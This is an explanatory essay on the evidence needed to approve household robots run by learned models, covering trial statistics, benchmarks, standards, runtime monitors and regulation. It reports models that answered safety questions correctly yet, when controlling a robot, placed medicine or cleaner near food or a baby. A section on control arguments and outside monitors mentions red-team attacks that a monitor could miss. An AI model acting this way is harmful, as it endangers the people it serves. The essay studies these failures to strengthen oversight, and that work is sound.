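Here *a* is the next stretch of movement in the recording, *o* is the recent images and joint positions, *c* is the instruction with any added detail, and π is the probability the model gives to that movement. The formula favors movements that resemble the recordings and has no separate term for harm, so the model learns caution only to the extent that the recordings show it.

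Some of the recordings show failures. People rate the recordings' quality from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes. When the robot is in use, the engineers always ask the model for quality 5 and no mistakes. This improves performance, but the robot can still make mistakes.

### Why nobody can list the actions in advance

A kitchen with 30 loose objects and 10 places to put them allows 300 single moves. A cleanup of ten moves can then go in

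300¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10²⁴

ways, before counting how the robot grips each object or who walks in. A manufacturer could sort these into a manageable number of types, as carmakers do with traffic scenarios. But small details decide which moves are dangerous. Putting a bottle in a low cupboard is fine if it holds vinegar, but not if it holds drain cleaner and a toddler lives in the house. A plastic bowl can go on the stove unless the stove is still hot.

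The developers can't say exactly what their robot has practiced, either. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a summary on the company's website, describes a robot that was told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It did part of the job after a few false starts, and did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company had collected no data for this task, but after a long search it found two recordings in its training data of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some from a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much training data, it is hard to tell which tasks are new to the model. A regulator who asked for tests on unfamiliar tasks would have the same difficulty.

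### How often the robots succeed

In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested an earlier model in three real homes that were not in its training data. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that the robots consistently put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials per task. The score measured progress, so a robot that put away half the dishes got about 50%. In separate tests in mock homes, the model did better the more places its training data covered. With data from 104 places, it did about as well as a model trained on data from the test homes.

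Ai and colleagues report success rates for π0.7 that are often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or with a robot new to the task. Even 90% is low for a job with several steps. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time and the robot can't recover from a failure, it finishes the job only 59% of the time.

These rates are also uncertain, because trials with real robots are slow and researchers run few of them. The table shows how precisely researchers could estimate a 90% success rate from different numbers of trials.

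| Trials | Successes | 95% interval for the true success rate | Who ran this many per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 55% to 99.7% | Black and colleagues, in real homes |
| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% | Toyota Research Institute, with real robots |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 94% | Toyota Research Institute, in simulation |

Ten trials remain common. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a paper from August, used ten per task on its real robots.

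Toyota Research Institute, the carmaker's research company, took more care than most in its testing. Its *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports 1,800 trials with real robots, run in random order by people who did not know which model was in control. An overlay on the camera picture helped them put every object back in the same place. Other staff rechecked about a quarter of the trials and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of those.

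A model trained on many tasks and then tuned for one did better overall than a model trained on that task alone. Success rates fell on most tasks when the team changed the conditions. The absolute rates are a poor guide to how a finished product would perform, because the team chose tasks hard enough to bring success to around 50%. At that rate, 50 trials give a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 64%.

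In simulation, the tuned model turned a cup upside down only 33.5% of the time, far less often than before tuning, and in 89 of 200 runs the robot never moved. This would worry anyone who has to approve such a model, although the problem disappeared when the team changed the conditions. The intervals also apply to only one trained copy of each model, and retraining could produce a better or worse one.

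Results from outside tests are more mixed. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tested four models on chores such as folding shorts and unzipping a bag. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, succeeded about 72% of the time in familiar setups and somewhat less often when objects were moved or unfamiliar. Two other general models succeeded only about 13% of the time, even in familiar setups.

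### Shared tests and generated video

Each laboratory has its own robots, objects and scoring, so success rates from different papers are hard to compare. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions compared models in pairs on the same type of robot, without a fixed list of tasks. More than 600 paired trials ranked seven models more accurately than conventional centralized tests did. This method makes it harder for a company to choose tasks that favor its model, but a ranking can't show whether even the best model is reliable enough for a home.

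A newer method replaces the real room with generated video. The robot's model proposes a movement, a video model generates what the cameras would then show, and the robot's model responds to that. Google DeepMind's robotics team reported in December 2025 that its video simulator correctly predicted which versions of its robot model would do better, based on a comparison with more than 1,600 real trials. The team could also add hazards to a scene without putting anyone at risk. As with the simulators that carmakers use, someone has to show that the results hold in reality, because a video model can convincingly show a glass staying upright when a real one would have tipped over.

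### Finishing the task and causing no harm

Nearly all these numbers measure whether the robot finished its task. Ai and colleagues score bagel toasting out of seven, with points for steps such as closing the toaster oven and turning the knob. A robot could earn all seven even if it knocked a glass onto the floor. A few of their scores include points for care, such as one for putting a knife back safely, but none measures how often the robot causes injury or damage.

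The two measures can conflict. Suppose one robot completes 95% of its tasks but injures someone once in 10,000 tasks, while another completes 60% and stands still whenever its confidence is low. The second robot may be safer around children despite its lower score.

*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) examined leading models in simulated homes and found many mistakes that the usual scoring leaves out. Black and colleagues removed trials they had cancelled because of robot failures, lack of time or other causes. Removing these trials is reasonable when comparing two models, but they may be the most informative ones for a safety regulator.

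Even 1,800 trials without an injury wouldn't establish that a robot is safe, because by the rule of three they would rule out only injury rates above one in 600 tasks. At that rate, a household robot that does ten tasks a day would cause an injury about every two months.

Black and colleagues' robots also lacked the separate safety system that makes a warehouse robot's evidence convincing. The model sent commands to a simple controller with no collision detection, so any protection against being hit by the arms had to come from the model or the people supervising the test. A commercial product could add a separate safety system, but a scanner that stops the robot whenever something comes close is poorly suited to a robot that has to touch things to do its job.

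### Whether the robots recognize danger

Some language-driven robots have carried out harmful instructions in researchers' tests. Developers therefore also test whether the models recognize a dangerous request or situation.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark draws some of its questions from hospital records of real injuries. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) reports that two leading models agreed with the expected answers to these questions about 90% of the time. Giving a model written rules of conduct (a "constitution") raised the best result to nearly 95%. With Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics as the constitution, the result was 92%.

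A model that answers 90% of such questions correctly still gets one in ten wrong. Correct answers also don't show that the robot has the skill to act on them. For example, the planning model may correctly answer that a pan is hot, but the arm's controller may still set a plastic bowl on it.

A second version, ASIMOV-2.0, added video and questions about the limits of a particular robot's body. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, summarizes three weaknesses it found:

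- Models understood danger better from text than from video.
- No model reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot, such as how much force it may use.
- Small models that run on the robot itself scored lower than large ones in the cloud.

The last result matters in a home with a poor internet connection, because a robot that relies on the cloud to make decisions needs a way to continue or stop safely when the connection drops.

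In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a test of whether the planning model refuses unsafe commands exchanged with the model that moves the robot, recognizes impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, calls the company's new planning model its safest so far at obeying safety limits and noticing people nearby, but the announcement gives no scores. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the model can stop the robot when someone comes too close, and the robot resumes once the area is empty. This resembles a warehouse robot's stop function, but it depends on a learned model recognizing the person. Google DeepMind says it combines such models with traditional physical safety measures, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) mentions collision avoidance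 as an example.

Following instructions well can be a hazard. Ai and colleagues told π0.7 to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, the opposite of what its training data showed, and it did this much better than earlier models. A robot that follows instructions more closely is more useful, but good behavior in its training data then offers less protection against a bad instruction.

### Where the robots work in late 2026

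Factories and warehouses can keep people away from the robot. When Agility Robotics' two-legged Digit began moving plastic bins commercially in a Georgia warehouse in 2024, it operated in an area closed to people. If a robot falls or makes an error in such an area, it mostly damages goods. The safety evidence then concerns the barrier and the switch that stops the robot when someone enters, so the ordinary rules for industrial robots cover most of that evidence.

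A home has no such barrier, so companies use remote operators. The Norwegian-American company 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for $20,000, but a person wearing a virtual reality headset controls it, according to the Russian magazine Компьютерра (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026). Physical Intelligence supplies the model for robots that fold laundry for customers in laundromats and homes, and remote specialists step in when the robots need help. Researchers were stricter still in *OWMM-Agent* (2025), where a robot in a real home carried out each action only after a person had approved it.

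An operator supplies judgment, much as a surgeon does for a surgical robot. But the operator sees the room through cameras, and skill with one robot doesn't fully carry over to another. Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice, to fold a shirt with a type of robot they had never used for that task. They succeeded in about 81% of 30 attempts. A year without accidents under remote control would also be weak evidence that the software can run the robot safely on its own, for the same reason that test miles with a safety driver are weak evidence about a driverless car.

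Some makers also obtain a test laboratory's mark. UL 3300, an American standard for service robots in homes and businesses, covers hazards such as fire, electric shock and movement near people. The mark shows that a laboratory assessed the machine against the standard, but not that the model will respond correctly to an open-ended instruction.

China is moving faster than most countries. In June 2026 its industry ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies started a program to put humanoids into regular use in selected settings and build the capacity to deploy 10,000 by the end of the year. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan to complete the standards by 2028, two years after the program's deadline. China has since approved six national humanoid standards, including one on how robots perceive their surroundings,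 according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A four-wheeled warehouse robot is usually safe once it has stopped and its motors have no power. A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts the power can make it fall on someone nearby.

Suppose a rigid robot of height *L* topples from its feet, with its weight spread evenly. Its head hits the floor at

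*v* = √(3*gL*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². For a robot 1.7 meters tall, this gives about 7 meters per second, or 25 km/h. Anyone within 1.7 meters could be in the way. A real robot has joints that bend, so it may land more softly.

The robot could kneel or sit down before its motors switch off. But the motors would then have to run for a second or two after someone presses the stop button, which is dangerous if an arm is crushing that person's hand. Designers could cut power to the arms at once and to the legs later. The software that keeps the robot balanced would then be part of a safety function, and the maker would have to show that it still works after whatever fault caused the stop. A lighter robot also helps, because it does less damage when it falls at the same speed.

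ISO is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it covers robots on legs, wheels or anything else, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company that takes part in the work. In June 2026 the text was a committee draft, still under review by the responsible committee before a wider vote. A second part will cover fitting the robots to a particular use.

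The draft excludes robots used in homes and robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A NEO that a remote operator steers around someone's living room would be excluded for both reasons. Novanta adds that the drafters want to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to reach them. This leaves room for new designs, but assessors will have to judge each manufacturer's solution to the falling problem for themselves.

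### The rules in homes

No US agency has to approve a household robot before it goes on sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission requires companies to report defects that could seriously hurt people, and it can seek a recall. The EU's new machinery regulation, including its rule on learned safety functions, will also apply to robots for the home. But it exempts some household appliances that other EU laws cover, so a company first has to determine which law applies to its robot.

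Standards are of limited help so far. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that none of five ISO texts meant for humanoid and legged robots had been published. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

The main standard for home robots is ISO 13482, from 2014, which ISO has been revising. It covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots that fetch and carry things, robots that support a person's movements, and robots that carry people. It excludes toys, medical devices and anything faster than 20 km/h. The maker follows much the same steps as under the industrial standards.

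ISO 13482 also addresses wrong decisions by a robot whose parts are all working. The maker has to keep the risk from such decisions acceptable, for example by using better sensors or restricting what the robot may do. For a robot that only carries trays, the maker can work through the likely errors, such as bringing the wrong tray or spilling hot soup. A robot told to tidy a child's bedroom has to judge whether a coin, a battery or a bottle of pills is safe to leave on a low shelf, and the standard has no test with a pass mark for that judgment.

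## Which evidence could carry over to general-purpose robots

Regulators accepted the evidence for cars, surgical robots, warehouse robots and drones because certain premises held, for example that the machine's task was known. A household robot with two arms on a wheeled base might cook, tidy and fetch things for an 84-year-old woman who lives alone, and steady her when she stands up. Its maker might release a newly trained model every month. Many of the premises fail for this robot, some of them only for certain kinds of harm.

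### Crushing a hand and handing over the wrong pills

If a robot presses a woman's hand against a table, a sensor can measure the force and the maker can cap it. If it hands her the wrong medicine, the harm depends on what the pills are and what she has already taken, even if every movement is slow, gentle and accurate. Similarly, the danger of putting a cloth on a stove depends on whether the stove is hot.

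In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) call protection against such harms "semantic safety". They note that the damage often comes long after the mistake. If the woman falls ill two days after a wrong dose, her family may never connect the illness with the robot, and the mistake won't appear in the robot's record. Most of the humanoid safety studies that Sárosi reviewed concern physical safety instead.

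*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve general vision-language models in 91 simulated household scenes where carrying out the instruction would be dangerous. When prompted to assess whether each instruction was risky, ten of the models classified it as risky more than 87% of the time. When the same models controlled a robot arm, on average they refused for safety reasons in 27% of runs, caused the harm in 37%, and failed for other reasons in the rest.

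The models did worst on poisoning, where they were told to put a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. They caused the harm in 61% of these runs and mentioned the hazard in about 8%. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two models that refused most often, sometimes placed medicine beside a baby while avoiding contact with the baby.

The team also tested eight vision-language-action models, the type that runs the household robot. The models almost never refused, and most did little harm because they usually failed at the task. After the researchers trained one of them, π0.5, on harmless demonstrations of similar tasks, its harm rate rose from 19% to 35%.

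These rates don't describe a real home, because all 91 scenes were designed to be dangerous. The simulator also had no heat or poison, so the team counted a dangerous arrangement of objects as harm. But the gap between answering and acting counts against any approval that relies on question-and-answer tests.

### What three million hours would show

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that the robot causes fewer than one serious injury per million hours. By the rule of three, that takes three million hours without a serious injury. A fleet of 1,000 robots working eight hours a day would reach that total in 375 days. If one injury occurs during that time, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 19 months. The target isn't especially strict, since a million robots that barely met it would seriously injure about 2,900 people a year working the same hours.

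A year of fleet operation is enough evidence only if nothing changes. The table covers the same fleet when the model changes or the regulator asks about a single task.

| What the maker wants to show | Event-free total it needs | Time for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one serious injury per million hours, with one unchanged model | 3 million hours | 375 days |
| The same, with a new model every 30 days and no credit for old hours | 3 million hours per model | Not possible, since each model gets only 240,000 hours |
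| The same for cooking alone, at half an hour a day | 3 million hours of cooking | 16 years |
| Fewer than one serious error per million medicine deliveries, at two a day | 3 million deliveries | 4 years |

A month of use without a serious injury would rule out only rates above one such injury per 80,000 hours. At that rate, the 1,000 robots would seriously injure about 36 people a year. A fleet of 12,500 could complete three million hours in a month, but its maker would have to put all 12,500 robots into homes before it had the evidence.

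A maker can ask a regulator to count hours run on the old model as evidence for the new one if it shows that the new model is no worse. It could replay recorded situations and check where the two models choose different actions. If they differ in 2% of situations, the old hours provide little evidence about how safe the new model is in those situations. One different choice can also lead the robot into situations that the recordings don't contain.

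Past operating hours are not evidence that a new task is safe. If the maker adds medicine deliveries after the first year, the three million hours include no medicine deliveries. The robot may also behave differently during its old tasks, because it could now be holding pills while soup is on the stove.

The number of homes matters as well as the number of hours. Suppose one home in 2,000 has something that the robot handles disastrously, such as an oxygen tank near the stove. The chance that none of the fleet's 1,000 homes has it is

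(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 61%,

however long the robots work there. A fleet of a million would meet it in about 500 homes.

Even counting the injuries that robots cause would be hard, because older people also fall without them. About 3 million older Americans go to an emergency department after a fall each year, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or roughly one in 20. If robots spent three million hours with older people and had no effect on how often they fell, about 17 such falls would still happen during that time. Someone would have to work out whether a robot had contributed to each fall, for example by leaving a shoe in the hallway.

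### The other premises

To show equivalence, the maker needs an accepted product that does the same job. A robot vacuum cleaner works in the same rooms but can't turn on a stove, and an industrial arm can lift a pan but works near trained adults. The maker could compare its robot with both, part by part, and still miss the danger of putting an arm that can reach a burner next to someone who can't move away quickly. In the FDA's process, a new intended use ends the comparison, and the woman can give this robot a new use at any time.

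A warehouse robot's stop function would get in the way of a robot that has to touch a person. Stopping also isn't always safe. If a household robot stops with a pan on a lit burner, the food keeps cooking.

Autonomous cars can be compared with human drivers because police and insurers record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive. Nobody seems to keep comparable figures on how often home aides or relatives injure the people they look after, per hour of care. A regulator would also have to choose whether to compare a care robot with a trained aide or with no help at all, which is the realistic alternative for many older people. A robot somewhat worse than a trained aide could still leave them safer than they would be with no help.

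Injury records offer a starting list of test scenarios. The US database used for Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 test receives about 500,000 reports a year, according to *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). Like records of human crashes, these reports omit mistakes that only a machine would make.

Testers can also combine actions and objects systematically. *OGAM* (2026), from the University of Oldenburg in Germany, chooses its test instructions so that every pair of elements occurs at least once. With 20 actions, 50 objects, 30 places and a stove that is on or off, there are 60,000 combinations, but as few as about 1,500 tests could cover every pair. These tests can miss dangers that depend on three elements together. They would include a cloth placed on the stove, but not necessarily while the stove is on.

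The walls of the woman's apartment limit where the robot can go, but not what can happen there. A car can detect heavy rain and pull over, whereas the household robot could detect that a visitor has arrived but not that the visitor is allergic to peanuts.

That also limits a safety case, whose narrower claims must together establish the main one. Engineers can fully support the claim that the arm never presses harder than 140 newtons, but nobody can show that any list of such claims is enough to establish that the robot does not endanger her.

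| Evidence | Premise | Does it hold here? | What could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | An accepted product does the same job | No | Accept one robot on other evidence, for fixed tasks, and compare later ones with it |
| Component failure rates | A separate safety function prevents the harm | For most collisions and crushing; not for harms that depend on meaning | Simple devices for particular hazards, such as a locked pill dispenser |
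| Test hours | Past hours resemble future ones | Only while the model, tasks and types of home stay the same | Separate counts for each version and task |
| Crash or injury records | A human benchmark exists | No | Injury rates for home aides, per hour and task |
| Scenario tests | The list covers the dangers | No | Injury records, combinations of three or more elements, near misses from use |
| Operating limits | The setting is bounded | The place is; its contents and visitors are not | Excluded tasks, hazards removed from the home |
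| Safety case | The narrower claims add up to the main one | Only for narrow claims | A main claim limited to listed tasks and supervised use |

### A simple monitor that can overrule the model

In runtime assurance, an unproven controller does the work while a simpler, proven system watches and takes over when necessary. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, describes the design for drones:

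- Engineers set bounds during design, such as a minimum height or an area the drone may not leave.
- A safety monitor checks continuously whether the drone is about to cross a bound.
- If it is, a switch hands control to a recovery function, for example one that climbs or lands.

As with a warehouse robot's stop function, the evidence covers the parts that stay the same, so it suits a robot whose model changes every month. The standard is meant to let makers upgrade the unproven part after certification while changing the approval as little as possible. The idea is also well tried. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to control systems of the 1990s. One co-author works at the FAA, but that doesn't make the paper the agency's position.

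*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots like the one in the kitchen need a safeguard outside the model that can stop an action and that the model cannot bypass. Training can improve a model's usual behavior, but training data contain few catastrophes, and a well-trained model will still meet situations it handles badly.

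Nagarajan and colleagues explain the aviation rule that makes this difficult. At every point where the controller operates, the designer needs a monitor that can detect the controller's misbehavior and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid operation there. Both are feasible for an arm moving near the woman's face, but no simple monitor can detect that the pills are the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues accept that physical filters miss such hazards and propose a second gate that screens the robot's plans. The aviation rule, applied strictly, would permit this robot to tidy slowly but forbid it to handle medicine.

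Some researchers build the monitor from a learned model instead. *Pre-VLA* (2026) uses a vision-language model to score each planned movement before the robot carries it out. Sinha and colleagues suspect that monitors for such robots may have to be "safety generalists" themselves. Such a monitor may well prevent injuries, but it needs the same kind of evidence as the robot. It may also fail when the robot does, because both learned from similar pictures and text and may misread the same unusual bottle.

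Some hazards are better handled by changing the kitchen. An induction stove heats metal pans and not cloth, although the glass stays hot after cooking. A locked dispenser can release only the dose that is due. Neither device has to interpret its surroundings, so engineers can test it by ordinary methods. But each deals with only one hazard, and a cloth left on a space heater can still catch fire.

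The recovery function is also a problem. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) put a light curtain, an emergency stop and a safety controller around a small walking robot at Siemens. They could use existing standards to assess everything up to the stop signal, but not the robot's response, because the robot stays upright only as long as its own uncertified software keeps working. A wheeled base avoids that problem, but the household robot is in much the same position while the woman is leaning on its arm, since cutting its power could let her fall.

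### Limits on force, speed and weight

Measured limits on force and speed are probably the best evidence a maker could offer today. A robot with weak motors, padded arms and a low top speed can't crush a hand, whatever commands its model sends. Laboratories can measure these limits, and the results don't depend on what the robot is told to do. They also stay valid after a model update, as long as the limits are built into the hardware or a separate controller.

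The force limits conflict with lifting people, which is part of the job. An arm held to 140 newtons, the older industrial limit for a clamped hand, could support about a fifth of a 70-kilogram woman's weight, which might steady her but would not lift her off the floor. If she had thin skin and brittle bones, the limit would probably need to be even lower.

Much of the energy that hurts people at home doesn't come from the robot's motors. Turning a stove knob takes little force. A mug of freshly boiled tea weighs about 300 grams and can scald someone badly, and a fatal dose of pills may weigh less than a spoon. Limits on force and speed would make most collisions harmless, but they would prevent almost none of the harm in the poisoning scenes in the study by Chang and colleagues.

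### Approval by task or by home

Regulators already approve surgical robots for specific operations and drones for particular flights. A household robot could likewise be approved first for laundry and tidying, and its maker could submit separate evidence for using the stove and later for handling medicine. The tests for each task could be fairly thorough, and the maker would rerun them after an update.

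Approval for specific tasks works only if the robot stays within them. A single instruction such as "make lunch" can involve a knife, a burner and a cleaning spray. Software that decides whether an instruction falls within the approval has to interpret language and will sometimes be wrong. A fixed menu of tasks avoids this problem but makes the robot much less general. Testing each task separately can also miss hazards that arise when tasks are combined. Forty tasks form 780 pairs, and a robot that passed its tests for tidying and for cooking may never have put away a towel while a burner was on.

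Approving robots one home at a time would give someone the role that the integrator has in a warehouse. An installer could fit the induction stove and the dispenser, mark the stairs and remove the space heater. But a visiting grandson could later leave a bag of coins and batteries on the floor. A survey is good evidence about fixed features such as stairs, but poor evidence about most other things in the home because they can change after the day it is done.

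Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, proposes sorting robots into four tiers by their physical abilities, autonomy and setting. Home robots with arms would be in the third tier, and humanoids in care settings would be in the fourth, which is the strictest. As worded, the fourth tier might exclude a wheeled robot that helps an equally frail person at home, because it isn't a humanoid. A robot bought for tidying also becomes a care robot when the owner's mother moves in, and no authority would know about the change. Ingold would also let makers get advance approval for categories of model updates, as the FDA does for medical software. That suits robots with a set list of tasks, because a pass mark has to be set for a particular task.

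### Gradual release under supervision

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) argues that strict approval before use is costly and holds back improvements, and that developers should establish safety gradually. For a household robot, remote operators might approve every action at first, then only the risky ones.

The rule of three gives a useful guide to the pace. If a maker has *n* clean hours and adds another *n*, the highest rate it can't yet rule out would produce

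(3/*n*) × *n* = 3

serious injuries in the new stage, whatever the size of *n*. So a maker that starts with 50,000 clean hours and doubles the total six times reaches 3.2 million hours, and at no stage does it risk many more than three injuries, if the robot and its tasks stay the same. Jumping straight from 50,000 hours to 1,000 robots for a year would risk about 175.

Supervised hours are weak evidence about unsupervised use, but a maker can learn more from them if the robot has to state its plan before acting. The maker can then count the dangerous plans that operators reject before anyone is hurt. Such plans are far more common than injuries, so the maker can measure their rate much sooner. It still has to show that operators recognize dangerous plans. For example, a camera view may not show them which pills are in the cup.

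Mahler points out that the EU's machinery regulation also treats supervision as crucial for autonomous machines. In a factory, the supervisor can be a trained employee, but in a home without a remote operator, the only person there may be the one the robot is supposed to help. Any visitors are also exposed to the risk without having agreed to it.

### Safety cases borrowed from frontier AI

Researchers have proposed safety cases for the most advanced AI models, whose possible uses are as open-ended as a general-purpose robot's. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several types of argument that these safety cases could use, three of which apply fairly directly to robots.

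An inability argument holds that the system can't cause the harm. It is strong when the limit is physical, such as weak arms or a locked dispenser, because the limit remains as the system becomes more skilled, but it is fragile when it rests on a lack of skill. Most of the vision-language-action models that Chang and colleagues tested did little harm because they were clumsy, and further training made some of them both more capable and more harmful. A maker that relied on clumsiness would therefore have a weaker argument each time it improved the model.

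A control argument assumes that the model may try to do something harmful and shows that outside safeguards would stop it. Evaluators have a team attack the safeguards and count how many attacks succeed, so the evidence covers only the attacks the team thought of. The household robot is more likely to cause harm by mistake than on purpose, but an attacking team would still find gaps in its safeguards, such as a failure to catch an instruction that calls drain cleaner "the blue bottle".

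A trustworthiness argument is the claim that the model behaves well even when it could do harm. For now, the gap between what models answered and what they did in the kitchen scenes is strong evidence against that claim. In about half of the harmful runs, the general models never mentioned the victim or the hazard.

No complete safety case for a household robot of this type appears to be public. Testing dangerous behavior in real homes is itself dangerous, so Sinha and colleagues argue that a safety case would have to rely mostly on simulation, question-and-answer tests and limited hardware trials. But those tests support a claim about injuries per hour only if someone has checked them against real use, so the case would still need operating hours from a gradual release.

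### Whether existing product law is enough

The United States relies on defect reports, recalls and lawsuits for household robots, as it does for knives and ladders, rather than approval before sale. Supporters of this approach could argue that a maker can repair a whole fleet overnight, and that requiring approval would delay help for people who need it now.

The closest thing to an official American statement concerns toys. In *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Feldman (2026) told a toy fair in February that the agency has "clear and sufficient statutory authority" over physical dangers from toys, including those with AI. He added that its data showed no injuries to children from AI in toys so far. Evidence about toys is a poor guide to the safety of a machine that can lift a pan.

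Feldman also said the agency has authority over physical harm only if a product's physical characteristics or operation proximately caused it. Handing over the wrong pills probably counts as the robot's operation. But if the robot tells the woman to take a second dose and she fetches it herself, the agency might have no power to act.

A product liability litigator writing on Mondaq, a site for legal articles, says that design defect, manufacturing defect and failure to warn all apply to home robots but that none fits cleanly, partly because the robot's neural network "rewrites itself". That is an exaggeration for a model that stays frozen between releases. An injured person who sues may still have to show which design would have been safer, which is hard when the design is billions of numbers. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies from December 9, 2026, makes this easier.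 It covers software and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent injuries that people will trace to them. That incentive is much weaker when a wrong dose goes unnoticed, or when a start-up will have no money left by the time claims arrive. Ingold would hold companies that follow recognized safety rules liable only for negligence, and all others liable regardless of fault. Ingold acknowledges that this requires a definition of compliance for each tier, and such definitions don't exist yet for home robots.

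China's industry ministry instead proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids on December 2, with comments open until December 9 (Stan, 2026, *Humanoid robot ethics standard*). They cover subjects such as mechanical and electrical safety, data recording and ethics, and the ethics standard extends to home and elderly care. Each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an incident to whoever is responsible. The identifier and recorded data could together help establish whether a robot contributed to a fall. None of the announced subjects clearly includes a test of whether a robot recognizes the wrong medicine.

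### The case against unrestricted use

Present evidence does not support unrestricted use, meaning any instruction, in any home, with nobody supervising. No fixed model has enough operating hours, no monitor has been proven to catch harms that depend on meaning, and even the better of the capable models caused harm in about a quarter of the dangerous kitchen scenes.

Simple changes can still make models safer. In the same study, reminding the models that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings cut the harm rate from 37% to 30%. But even if models improve quickly, they still have far to go. Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in 1,000 hours and a wrong action there seriously injures someone one time in ten. To stay below one serious injury per million hours, the robot can choose wrongly in at most 1% of those situations. These two frequencies are invented, and nobody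 has measured the real ones in homes, which is another reason to doubt any claim that a robot is ready.

Waiting also harms people, because without the robot the woman may fall while reaching for a heavy pan, or have to leave her home. That is a serious argument for letting her have a slow, weak robot that tidies, stays away from the stove and the medicine, and has a remote operator on call, but not for one that will attempt anything she asks. Regulators haven't given that much freedom even to driverless cars or delivery drones, which have only one job each.
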